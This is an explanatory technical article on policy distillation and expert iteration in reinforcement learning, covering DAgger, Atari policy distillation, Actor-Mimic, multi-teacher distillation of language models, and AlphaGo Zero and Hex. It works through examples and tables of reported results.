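# Policy distillation and expert iteration in reinforcement learning

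## Policies, teachers and students

Policy distillation and expert iteration both train a neural network to copy something that already acts well. In policy distillation, the network copies one or more trained networks, usually to get a smaller network or a single one that can do several jobs. In expert iteration, it copies a search, a program that tries out continuations from the current position before picking a move. The search then uses the improved network to look ahead more effectively, the network copies the better search, and the cycle repeats. Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions.

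### A small game

A player on a river bank has three options. Giving up ends the game with 0 points, and taking a detour ends it with 6. Crossing leads onto a bridge, where the player can end the game by running, for 10 points, or by stopping, for 0.

The bank and the bridge are the *states* of this game, the options are *actions* and the points are *rewards*. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability for each available action. Suppose that a certain policy crosses half the time and takes the detour otherwise, and that on the bridge it runs with probability 0.7. The *value function* V gives the total reward a player can expect from a state onwards under that policy, so the bridge has a value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward the player can expect after taking that action now and following the policy from then on. On the bank, crossing has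 a Q-value of 7, the detour 6 and giving up 0. The value of a state is the average of its Q-values, weighted by the policy π:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

which for the bank comes to 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the general definitions, which also include a discount factor that shrinks later rewards so that endless games have finite totals.

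Q-values depend on the policy as well as the game. If the player always ran on the bridge, for example, the Q-value of crossing would be 10. Q-values can also be used to improve a policy, because a player who takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state does at least as well as one who follows the original policy.

### Learning from the whole distribution

A network that chooses among options usually ends in a row of raw scores z, one for each option. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

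p(a) = exp(z(a)/τ) / Σ exp(z(b)/τ)

The sum runs over all the options b, and τ is the softmax temperature. With the three Q-values at the river bank as scores, a temperature of 1 gives crossing a probability of 0.73, the detour 0.27 and giving up less than 0.001. At a temperature of 5, the probabilities are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12. At 0.1, the probability of crossing is almost 1.

The teacher's single best choice here is to cross. A student that sees only this label cannot learn that the detour is nearly as good, or that giving up is a disaster. Distillation therefore trains the student on the teacher's full row of probabilities. The standard measure of the student's error is the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution p and the student's distribution q:

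H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

If the teacher puts all its probability on one action, this shrinks to the ordinary loss for training a classifier on a label. A close relative is the KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so when the student lowers one, it also lowers the other. The value of the KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the teacher divides its probability evenly between crossing and the detour, and the student crosses 99% of the time, the divergence with the teacher first is 1.61, because the student rarely takes an action that the teacher often takes. With the student first, it is only 0.64. As *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains for language models, the student-first form heavily penalises outputs that the teacher finds improbable but hardly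 penalises the student for missing some of the teacher's alternatives.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used image classifiers to argue for training the student on the teacher's full output distribution. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a much smaller one of being a carrot. The ratio between these probabilities reflects how the network generalises, but both are too small to affect the cross-entropy much. So they raised the temperature in both networks during training, which enlarges the small probabilities, and set the student's back to 1 afterwards.

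On handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the small network had no other protection against overfitting and the large one had several. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognised all but 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they corrected its bias against the class it had never seen, it missed only 14. The student had learned about threes from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

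*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015) gives a further reason to avoid single labels for policies. Several actions often have nearly equal Q-values, so the "best" one may rank first because of noise in the teacher's training.

### Why a policy is harder to copy than a classifier

Unlike an image classifier's predictions, a policy's actions affect which inputs it receives next. This breaks the usual assumption of supervised learning that training and test examples come from the same source.

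Training a policy on a teacher's behaviour is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, records the states a teacher visits and the actions it takes there, and trains the student to predict those actions. Because the training data contains only states the teacher visited, a mistake may take the student to a state where its training is of little help and another mistake is more likely.

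Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take an episode of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and a student that disagrees with the teacher with probability ε in the states the teacher visits. Writing J for the expected total cost of an episode:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The bound is quadratic in T because the student can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can spoil all the steps that follow, of which there are up to T. This is the worst case, but it can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a sequence of 100 steps, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes,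 compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not cause further mistakes.

The problem also arises outside games. A language model may learn from a teacher's text but then has to continue its own, and *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same worst-case quadratic growth in error with the length of the text. The problem can be worse for robots. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), error in continuous control can grow exponentially, whatever the learning procedure.

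More of the same data may not help. Ross and colleagues used a human driver's laps to train a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game. The track floats in space, and the kart kept falling off however many laps they added. The laps were nearly all alike and showed almost nothing about how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The student would end up pressed against an obstacle, where it had never seen the teacher, and get stuck.

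### DAgger

The remedy of Ross and colleagues is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The student supplies the states and the teacher supplies the labels.

1. The teacher plays some episodes, and the student trains on the teacher's actions.
2. The student plays. In every state it reaches, the teacher states which action it would have taken.
3. These new pairs of state and action join all the earlier ones, and the student trains again on the whole collection.
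4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the best student on a validation test is the result.

In an optional variant, the teacher takes some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a weak early student does not fill the dataset with states that a better student would never reach. On the floating track, the DAgger student stopped falling off after 15 rounds, while a student trained with an earlier iterative method by Ross and Bagnell still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The gain over plain copying was much smaller in handwriting recognition, from 83.6% of characters to 85.5%, where the student's output affects only one input to the next prediction.

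The theoretical gain comes from measuring ε in the states that the student itself visits. Compare an episode in which the student plays the first ten steps and the teacher the rest with one in which the student plays eleven. The two differ by a single action of the student's. If that action departs from the teacher's, the damage is at most some number u, the most that one wrong action can cost when the teacher plays on from there. A departure has probability ε, and there are T steps at which to make this comparison, so

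J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

With 100 steps, an error rate of one in a thousand and a u of 5, the extra cost is at most 0.5, compared with 10 under the bound for plain copying. DAgger's guarantee adds a small constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

The result depends heavily on u. If the teacher can repair a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear, but if one wrong step loses everything, u can be as large as T and the advantage over plain copying disappears. The result also requires that some policy the student can represent agrees with the teacher across all the states collected, and that the training procedure does almost as well over the rounds as the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues prove their guarantees for strongly convex losses, a condition that deep networks do not meet. A teacher must also be available to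 label the states the student reaches, which is much easier when the teacher is a program than when it is a person.

Later theory has narrowed the gap between the two methods. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses plain copying with the logarithmic loss used in the cross-entropy formula above. It bounds the student's departure from the teacher over a whole episode, whereas the older argument bounds the departure at each step and adds up the bounds. If the teacher always takes the same action in the same state and the student applies one rule at every step, the student's shortfall in performance relative to the teacher grows only linearly with the length of the episode. Without further assumptions about the student, no interactive method can do better. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not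 make the student worse relative to its teacher.

Foster and colleagues' work corrects the idea that plain copying is bound to fail in long episodes, but its main results assume that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly. A student with a fraction of the teacher's parameters may well be unable to do so. When the teacher chooses at random among actions, quadratic growth is in general unavoidable. Foster and colleagues think that the practical benefits of interaction are probably real and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

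On-policy distillation later brought DAgger's division of labour to language model training. As *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes it, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies targets at each point the student reaches. The method also inherited a weakness from DAgger, because it assumes that the teacher's advice is sound in situations the teacher would not have got into. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports that a language model that solves problems well by itself may still be an unreliable guide when it has to continue a student's text.

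### Fixed teachers and teachers that search

Everything so far applies to any teacher that can provide an action, or a distribution over actions, for a given state. How well the student can eventually perform depends heavily on the kind of teacher. The teacher may be an agent that has finished training, like the frozen game-playing networks that Rusu and colleagues distilled. Its output for a given state then stays the same throughout the student's training. The teacher may also be a search, whose strength depends on how much computing time it gets and on what guides it. If the student guides the search, the teacher improves as the student does.

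A search can also serve as a teacher without such guidance. The Mario teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014) trained deep networks to imitate another planner with that access, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly simulates continuations from the current position and spends more simulations on moves that look promising. The search ran 10,000 simulations per move in most games and took seconds to choose, while the network chose in about a ten-thousandth of a second using only the last four screens.

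One student learned from 800 games played by the search. Another learned from 200 such games and then from 600 of its own, in which the search labelled every state with the move it would have chosen. Guo and colleagues identify this second method as a special case of DAgger. The table compares the students' average scores with those of the search and of DQN, the leading network of the time, which learned Q-values from the screen and the score without a teacher.

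| Game | DQN | Student, search's games only | Student, own games added | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 175 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 558 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 672 | 670 | 2,354 |

Both students beat DQN in every game except Pong, and playing its own games gave the second student a clear advantage over the first in four of the seven. Neither played as well as the search. A third student, which was trained to reproduce the search's numerical estimate for every action, did clearly worse than the first in four games, so a more detailed target does not necessarily help.

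In Seaquest, the player earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but collecting them takes more steps than the search looked ahead. The search therefore did not go after the divers, and neither did the networks trained to copy it. More training could not have fixed this, because the search did not use the network and looked no further ahead after 800 games than at the start. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, addressed this limitation with expert iteration, in which each new student guides the next round of search. They note that without this step, the version of their algorithm that keeps all its earlier data is DAgger.

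## Copying trained agents into one network

Policy distillation in its original form needs no search, because the teacher has already finished learning. Rusu and colleagues took DQN agents, each trained on one Atari game, and taught new networks to play from the agents' outputs alone:

1. The trained DQN plays its game. It takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for 5% of moves, which are random and keep the games from repeating.
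2. A memory stores the screens, along with the Q-values that the DQN gave to all the available actions. It holds the latest ten hours of play.
3. After each new hour of play, the student takes 10,000 training steps on batches from the memory.

The teacher chooses every move, so the student never sees the results of its own mistakes, which it would under DAgger. Each single-game student learned from 500 hours of play, less than half as much as its teacher needed. Rusu and colleagues tested teachers and students from positions that human experts had reached, so that no network could score well by repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

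### Choosing the loss

The stored Q-values can train a student in several ways. With a squared-error loss, the student's outputs z are predictions of the Q-values themselves:

L = Σ [Q(a) − z(a)]²

With a best-action loss, the student learns to predict only the action a* that the teacher ranked highest:

L = −log q(a*)

With a KL loss, a softmax at temperature τ first turns the teacher's Q-values into probabilities p, and the student's probabilities q have to match them:

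L = KL(p‖q)

The squared error between a student's Q-values and its teacher's mostly measures differences that have no effect on play. Suppose the teacher's Q-values are 10.00 for moving left, 10.02 for moving right and 9.90 for firing. A student that swaps the top two values moves left instead of right, but its squared error is just 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008. A student that overestimates all three values by 1 plays exactly like the teacher, yet its error is 3, almost four thousand times as large.

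The best-action loss relies on a single label, which a small error in the teacher's estimates can change. Here, an error of 0.03 in the teacher's estimate for left would have changed the label from "right" to "left".

With the KL loss, the result depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the targets are about 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31, which hardly favour any action. At 0.01, they are about 0.12, 0.88 and 0.00, which clearly favour one action but still teach the student that left is a reasonable second choice. If the student swapped the top two probabilities, the KL divergence would be 1.52.

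Hinton and colleagues had raised the temperature because a classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class. Q-values need a lower temperature because they lie close together in most states. An Atari agent acts 15 times a second, so a single action rarely changes the expected score by much. Rusu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 down to 0.001 and settled on 0.01. The table gives each student's score as a percentage of its teacher's, for students of the same size as the teacher.

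| Game | Squared error | Best action only | KL, temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| Freeway | 99.4 | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pong | 94.4 | 94.9 | 100.9 |
| Q*bert | 122.2 | 147.6 | 155.0 |

The KL loss performed best in every game. The comparison slightly favours it because Rusu and colleagues chose the temperature on the same four games, but the squared-error student did too badly in Breakout for that to explain the result.

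### Smaller students and shared students

Across ten games, students with 25%, 7% and 4% of the teacher's parameters achieved geometric means of 108%, 102% and 84% of their teachers' scores. These averages hide one poor result in Space Invaders, where the three sizes reached only 79%, 49% and 21%.

Earlier work had found that smaller DQNs play considerably worse than larger ones when they learn the games by themselves. Rusu and colleagues suggest that learning a policy takes more capacity than holding the finished one. During training, a DQN has to represent a long series of changing policies and pick up quickly on the rare moves that lead to a high score, while the student only has to fit the final policy.

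Rusu and colleagues also distilled teachers for several games into one network. The games shared about 90% of the parameters, and each had its own small output section. With three games and a network about the size of one teacher, the student averaged 116.9% of its teachers' scores. A DQN of the same design that learned the three games jointly from rewards reached 83.5%. Rusu and colleagues attribute the DQN's lower score to interference between the policies, the different scales of the games' rewards and the instability of learning values. Distillation avoids much of this because the softmax puts every game's targets on the same scale from 0 to 1.

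With ten games, the student averaged 89.3% of its teachers' scores, although its network was four times as large as a single teacher's. It beat its teachers in five games, by as much as 55% in Seaquest, but reached only 55% of the teacher's score in Beam Rider and 32% in Space Invaders. Rusu and colleagues state in their abstract that the multi-game student outperforms its single-game teachers. That is true of the three-game student, whose lead comes mostly from Q*bert, but not of the ten-game student. The ten-game result is still useful because one network replaced ten that together had two and a half times as many parameters, and joint DQN training on the ten games had failed to beat chance in most of them.

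Rusu and colleagues explain that a student can outperform its teacher because distillation acts as regularisation, meaning that it discourages a network from fitting noise. The teacher's Q-values contain errors left over from its training, and a student that learns the general pattern of the teacher's choices can lose some of these errors. The success of the smaller students is consistent with this explanation, but no experiment in the paper isolates the effect.

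In a final experiment, the student learned while the teacher was still training. A DQN's score swings widely during training, so Rusu and colleagues saved the network each time it reached a new best score and trained the student to copy the latest saved version. The student's play was far steadier than the DQN's and ended at a similar level. The teacher improved during this process, as it does in expert iteration, but the student did not contribute to that improvement.

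### Actor-Mimic

Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar method at the same time. They also turned the Q-values of DQN teachers into probabilities, but the student chose the moves during training, as in DAgger, because this worked better in their experiments. The policy loss for one teacher is the cross-entropy

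L = −Σ p(a|s) log q(a|s)

The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would make the student less likely to choose the teacher's preferred actions. The paper's later analysis uses the correct form.

An optional second loss is the squared error of a small extra network that predicts the activations in the teacher's last hidden layer from those in the student's. Minimizing this error trains both the extra network and the student. If the prediction is perfect, the student's features contain all the information in the teacher's.

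Parisotto and colleagues prove that training converges to a single policy even though the student keeps changing the states it learns from. The proof covers students whose scores are a linear function of fixed features, and it requires weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which they did not use in their experiments. It also requires that a small change in the scores cause only a small change in behaviour. An agent that usually takes its top-ranked action does not meet this condition, because a small change in the scores can change which action ranks first.

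One student of the same size as a single teacher learned eight games. Its average score late in training, as a percentage of the teacher's, was:

| Game | Student's mean score, % of teacher's |
|---|---|
| Atlantis | 288 |
| Breakout | 127 |
| Enduro | 109 |
| Boxing | 94 |
| Pong | 78 |
| Space Invaders | 68 |
| Crazy Climber | 59 |
| Seaquest | 28 |

The Atlantis figure is high mainly because the teacher was unstable. That DQN's average score had fallen to about a tenth of its best, and the student's best score was only 8% above the teacher's best. For Seaquest, Parisotto and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher may be hard to copy. This cannot fully explain the result, because Rusu and colleagues' students comfortably beat a weak Seaquest teacher. Temperature is another possible cause. Actor-Mimic used a temperature of 1 throughout, which gives nearly uniform targets wherever the Q-values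 are close, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

Parisotto and colleagues also tested whether a student's knowledge carries over to new games. They trained larger students on 13 games, removed the final softmax and used the networks as starting points for ordinary DQN training on seven others. After 3 million frames of Breakout, the pretrained network scored 216 and a randomly initialised one scored 29. At the same point in Star Gunner, the network that had also learned to predict its teachers' features scored about 18,100, while the randomly initialised network and the one pretrained without feature prediction both scored below 1,000. But pretraining hurt performance in Robotank, where the pretrained networks scored about 23 after 10 million frames and the randomly initialised one scored 34. Robotank was the only first-person 3D game in the set, so features learned from the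 other games may have been of little use.

### Who should play, and which loss is sound

During training, Rusu and colleagues let the teacher choose the moves, while Parisotto and colleagues let the student choose them. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on 1,000 random grid worlds, which are small mazes with rewards in some squares. On average, the student matched the teacher's score in a third as many training steps when it chose the moves as when the teacher did. When the teacher chose, the student copied it more closely, but only in the states the teacher visits, and this advantage matters little once the student acts alone. The difference between the methods shrank as the teachers became more random, because a more random teacher visits more of the maze.

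Letting the student play creates a mathematical problem. The usual method reduces the student's error in the states it has just visited, but ignores how each update changes which states the student will visit next. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, as a result, the updates do not in general follow the gradient of any loss function. Training still converges if the student stores a separate policy for every state and learns only from the teacher, but it may not converge if the student also learns from the game's rewards. In their counterexample, the student cannot distinguish two states that the teacher can, and its policy oscillates forever.

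The repair is to add the missing effect as a reward, so that the student also learns to avoid states in which it will disagree with the teacher. Czarnecki and colleagues get the best results from a loss that puts the student first:

L = E[Σ −log p(a|s)]

The average is over the states and actions in the student's own play, so the student learns to act in ways that are probable under the teacher's policy. The method computes the effect of the current action exactly, by averaging over all possible actions, and treats only later effects as a reward. A version that treated everything as a reward learned drastically more slowly as the number of useless actions grew to about 4,000, because its estimates became too noisy.

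A KL divergence with the teacher first goes by the name of *forward KL*, and one with the student first is *reverse KL*. The order also decides whether KL and cross-entropy are interchangeable as losses. They are with the teacher first, but with the student first they differ by the student's own entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability:

KL(q‖p) = H(q, p) − H(q)

The cross-entropy H(q, p) alone is lowest when the student always takes the teacher's most probable action. Subtracting the student's entropy H(q) gives the reverse KL divergence, which, like forward KL, is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. When the student cannot do this, forward KL favours covering the teacher's likely actions, while reverse KL favours avoiding its unlikely ones.

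Copying a teacher closely is a drawback when the teacher makes mistakes. Czarnecki and colleagues altered a teacher so that its top choice was wrong in a quarter of states. Students that copied it fully improved at first and then got worse, ending at 2 to 4 points. A student that copied it only where the teacher's expected reward exceeded its own reached about 7 points. Students therefore do not lose their teacher's errors automatically, although the Atari results might suggest that they do. These experiments used small mazes and no deep networks.

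### Merging specialist language models

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the text so far, and its actions are the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers in 2026 use distillation on these models much as Rusu and colleagues did on Atari agents. They train separate specialists, mostly by reinforcement learning, and then merge them into one student through on-policy distillation with several teachers. For a prompt in domain i, the usual loss is

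L = E[(1/T) Σ KL(q(·|s) ‖ pᵢ(·|s))]

where the sum runs over the T positions in the student's answer, s is the text up to each position and pᵢ is the teacher for that domain.

DeepSeek (2026) used this method to build DeepSeek-V4, where it entirely replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe similar merges.

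| Model | Total parameters | Teachers | What the teacher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion (Pro), 284 billion (Flash) | More than ten, including mathematics, coding and agent tasks | Every possible next token |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | Seven: six trained by reinforcement learning, one by supervised fine-tuning | Only the token the student wrote |
| Beam | 501 billion | Two: an agentic expert and an alignment expert | Every possible next token |

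Motif Technologies favors separate training because automatic graders differ widely in speed and in how much their rewards vary, and because mixing unrelated rewards ties together problems that would otherwise stay separate. These reasons resemble Rusu and colleagues' explanation of why joint DQN training failed.

The last column of the table shows a choice between more computation and more noise. Suppose the student gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Full-vocabulary scoring computes the divergence exactly, as 0.31. Sampled-token scoring uses only the token the student wrote, and its reward is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's, which is +0.41 for A and −1.39 for B. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, these rewards average to −0.31, the negative of the divergence, but any single sample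 may be far off. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable. Full scoring involves more than 100,000 tokens at every position, so DeepSeek stores the teacher's last internal activations and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. Reflection does the same and reports that full scoring then takes about as long as sampled scoring. Motif Technologies' software also supports full scoring, but the company used sampled scoring and discarded tokens whose probability had shifted too far between when the text was written and when the model was updated.

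Reflection treats the student's text as fixed when it computes each update, a shortcut that Czarnecki and colleagues criticised. However, their example of endless oscillation depended on an additional reward, and neither Beam nor Motif 3 used one at this stage.

There is less evidence on how well the merges worked. DeepSeek credits the method with avoiding the loss of performance that often follows from averaging models' weights or from mixed reinforcement learning, but gives no measurements for the merging stage. Motif Technologies compares its model with other companies' models but not with its own seven teachers. Reflection does compare its merged model, Beam, with its two teachers. During training, the agentic expert graded all of Beam's answers in mathematics, coding and search, and the alignment expert graded those in conversation and safety. For instruction following and long documents,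 each answer went to one of the two at random. Beam scored 67.1 on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, against 62.2 for the agentic expert, but 40.2 against 43.4 on another, DeepSWE. On a test of reasoning over long documents it scored 78.7, just above the alignment expert's 78.0 and far above the agentic expert's 66.3. These scores measure ability and don't show whether a student also adopts its teacher's aims.

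Before the merge, Reflection fine-tuned the student on both experts' training data and on text the experts had written. This step alone did not recover both experts' performance, though Reflection gives no figures. Reflection also checked whether the student had learned two separate modes, one per teacher, by placing hard reasoning problems inside casual conversation. The models still reasoned well, but they sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, unless the prompt included stronger cues.

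### Abilities that fail to transfer

Controlled experiments show that a merged student can fail almost completely to learn one of its teachers' abilities. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained five teachers from one 4-billion-parameter model. They used reinforcement learning for the finance and instruction-following teachers, and supervised fine-tuning on worked examples for the medicine, law and tool-use teachers. The last column averages the share of each teacher's improvement that the student recovered.

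| Model | Medicine | Law | Finance | Instructions | Tool use | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.5 | 61.8 | 59.1 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 0% |
| Teachers | 80.7 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 59.4 | 66.7 | 100% |
| Plain distillation | 69.1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 56.9 | 7.9 | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuning first | 73.9 | 68.2 | 71.1 | 53.4 | 31.6 | 59.0% |
| Iterative merging | 76.6 | 70.9 | 74.0 | 57.8 | 69.3 | 86.9% |

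Plain distillation transferred the skills of the two reinforcement-learning teachers but little from the other teachers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the student's starting point, because a teacher's scores may be of little use if the student's early text is unlike anything that teacher would produce.

Their remedy, iterative merging, works on the models' parameters. A teacher's *task vector* is its parameters minus the starting model's, and records what the teacher's training changed. The student begins as the starting model plus the average of the five task vectors. After every 25 updates, the method adds 0.3 times the task vector for each ability that has recovered 60% or less of its teacher's improvement, and distillation continues. Recovery depended heavily on when the task vectors were added. It was 79.0% when Kim and colleagues added the same total amounts at the start, and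 23.3% when they added them after distillation. A student's early scores were also a poor predictor of its final ones. The fine-tuned student began ahead of one merged student on tool use but finished behind it. The method requires all the teachers to share the student's architecture and starting point.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, studied six specialists that had trained for longer and moved further from their common starting model. Plain distillation recovered 30.0% of the specialists' average gain and made the student worse than before at agentic business tasks. Iterative merging recovered 79.8%, and Liang and colleagues' own recipe recovered 97.0%. The recipe starts from an average of all the models and trains mainly on questions that a specialist answers correctly and the student does not. Each teacher gets equal weight, and a frozen copy of the initial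 student acts as an extra teacher to limit forgetting. A short final round then targets tasks where the student still lags. The specialists were only 3.6 points better than the starting model on average, so the recipe's lead over iterative merging is about 0.6 points. Its 97.0% is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 86.9%, because Liang and colleagues divide the student's total gain by the teachers' total gain, while Kim and colleagues average five separate percentages. Kim and colleagues' scores would give about 95% by Liang and colleagues' measure.

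A different problem arises when a teacher descends from another model than the student does. Its probabilities then reflect its specialist training as well as habits it had before. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, remove the habits by subtracting the raw scores of the teacher's own base model, and add what remains to the scores of the student's starting model:

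z(target) = z(start) + Σ [z(teacher) − z(base)]

Having three teachers score the same text together raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average on mathematics tests from 29.4% to 33.5%. Using two teachers barely changed that average. When Xu and colleagues sent each prompt to a single teacher and mixed the subjects throughout training, the gain was only 0.9 points.

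## Copying a search into a network

Two groups independently developed expert iteration, in which the student network learns from a search that it also guides. Anthony and colleagues tested it on the board game Hex, and DeepMind used it to build the Go program AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without any human games.

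### How AlphaGo Zero searches

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For a position s, it gives a probability p for every move and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. The search is a form of MCTS. It builds a tree of positions, and for every move a from a position s it stores the network's probability P(s, a), called the prior, the number of visits N(s, a) and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it has reached through that move. Each simulation has three steps:

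1. Select: starting from the current position, the search follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a) until it reaches a position it has not evaluated.
2. Expand and evaluate: the network looks at this position once. Its move probabilities become the priors there, and its value v is the result of the simulation.
3. Back up: every move on the path gains one visit, and v enters its average, seen from the side of the player who makes that move.

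The term U is a bonus for exploration, and the rule that uses it is known as PUCT:

U(s, a) = c P(s, a) √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

A move with a high prior and few visits has a large bonus. As visits accumulate the bonus shrinks, and the average value matters more. When the search ends, the visit counts become probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

π is a softmax over the logarithms of the visit counts. At a temperature of 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, and near 0, nearly all the probability goes to the most visited move.

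Suppose the network gives three moves priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search divides 1,600 simulations among them as 400, 1,120 and 80. The visit distribution is then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The cross-entropy between this target and the network's probabilities is 1.09. It would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network matched the target exactly, so training can reduce it by at most 0.34.

A small difference in value can cause a shift of this size. If c is 1, the three bonuses at the end of the search are about 0.060, 0.011 and 0.049. The search always follows the highest total, which keeps the totals roughly level. The second move's average value is therefore only about 0.05 above the first's. The third move's value is slightly above the first's, although it received a fifth as many visits. Visit shares therefore reflect the probabilities the network gave the moves before the search, as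 well as what the search found.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero repeats four steps, which in practice run in parallel:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. A search takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. For every position, the program records the visit distribution π and the winner z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
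3. The network trains on positions from the latest 500,000 games.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one, both using search. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the self-play.

The loss in the third step is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner, and the second is the cross-entropy between the visit distribution and the network's move probabilities. The third penalises large parameters θ, and its constant c is unrelated to the one in PUCT. The 55% threshold guards against luck, since a network of equal strength would pass only about 2% of the time.

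The program also has to keep trying moves that the network rates poorly. If a good move had a prior near zero, the search might never visit it, and training on the resulting target would keep its prior low. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the priors at the root of the tree during self-play. It also picks each of the first 30 moves of a game with probability proportional to its visit count, which makes the games more varied.

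Silver and colleagues describe MCTS as a policy improvement operator, a procedure that takes a policy and returns a stronger one. Their training loop alternates this improvement with evaluation, in which the network learns to predict who wins when the improved policy plays. Policy iteration, a method dating from 1960, alternates the same two steps. The rules of Go determine the winner, so the loop gets a training signal from the real game that does not depend on the network's own estimates.

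### Expert iteration in Hex

In Hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom of the board with a chain of stones, and the other tries to connect the left and right. Anthony and colleagues used a 9-by-9 board and first tested the copying step alone. The teacher was plain MCTS, which ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network and evaluated positions mainly by playing random moves to the end of the game.

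One student learned to predict the move that the search chose, and another learned the distribution of the search's visits across moves. After 100,000 positions, the first mispredicted the chosen move in 47.0% of cases and the second in 47.7%. But the second student was stronger by 50±13 Elo points, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of games. When two moves are almost equally good, the search divides its visits between them, so the loss penalizes confusing them only slightly and training can focus on decisions that matter more.

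After three rounds of DAgger, the second student won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, effectively a tie, while needing only one pass of the network per move. Anthony and colleagues then used the student to guide the search by adding a bonus for moves the student rated highly. The guided search won 97% of games against the plain one. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original version, so guidance improved play far more than spending the same extra computing time on simulations would have.

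Anthony and colleagues compared the full expert iteration loop with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network directly from rewards, and REINFORCE does this by making moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Both methods started from the same network. For the same number of network evaluations, expert iteration produced stronger players, and it improved steadily in all five runs. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the search keeps the student from adapting too closely to its current opponent, because the search considers several replies to each move. Later students, playing without search, comfortably beat the searches that had taught earlier students.

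The final player won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. The test used a smaller board than tournaments do, and it did not include the newer MoHex 2.0, which was unavailable and was about 250 Elo stronger than version 1.0 on an 11-by-11 board.

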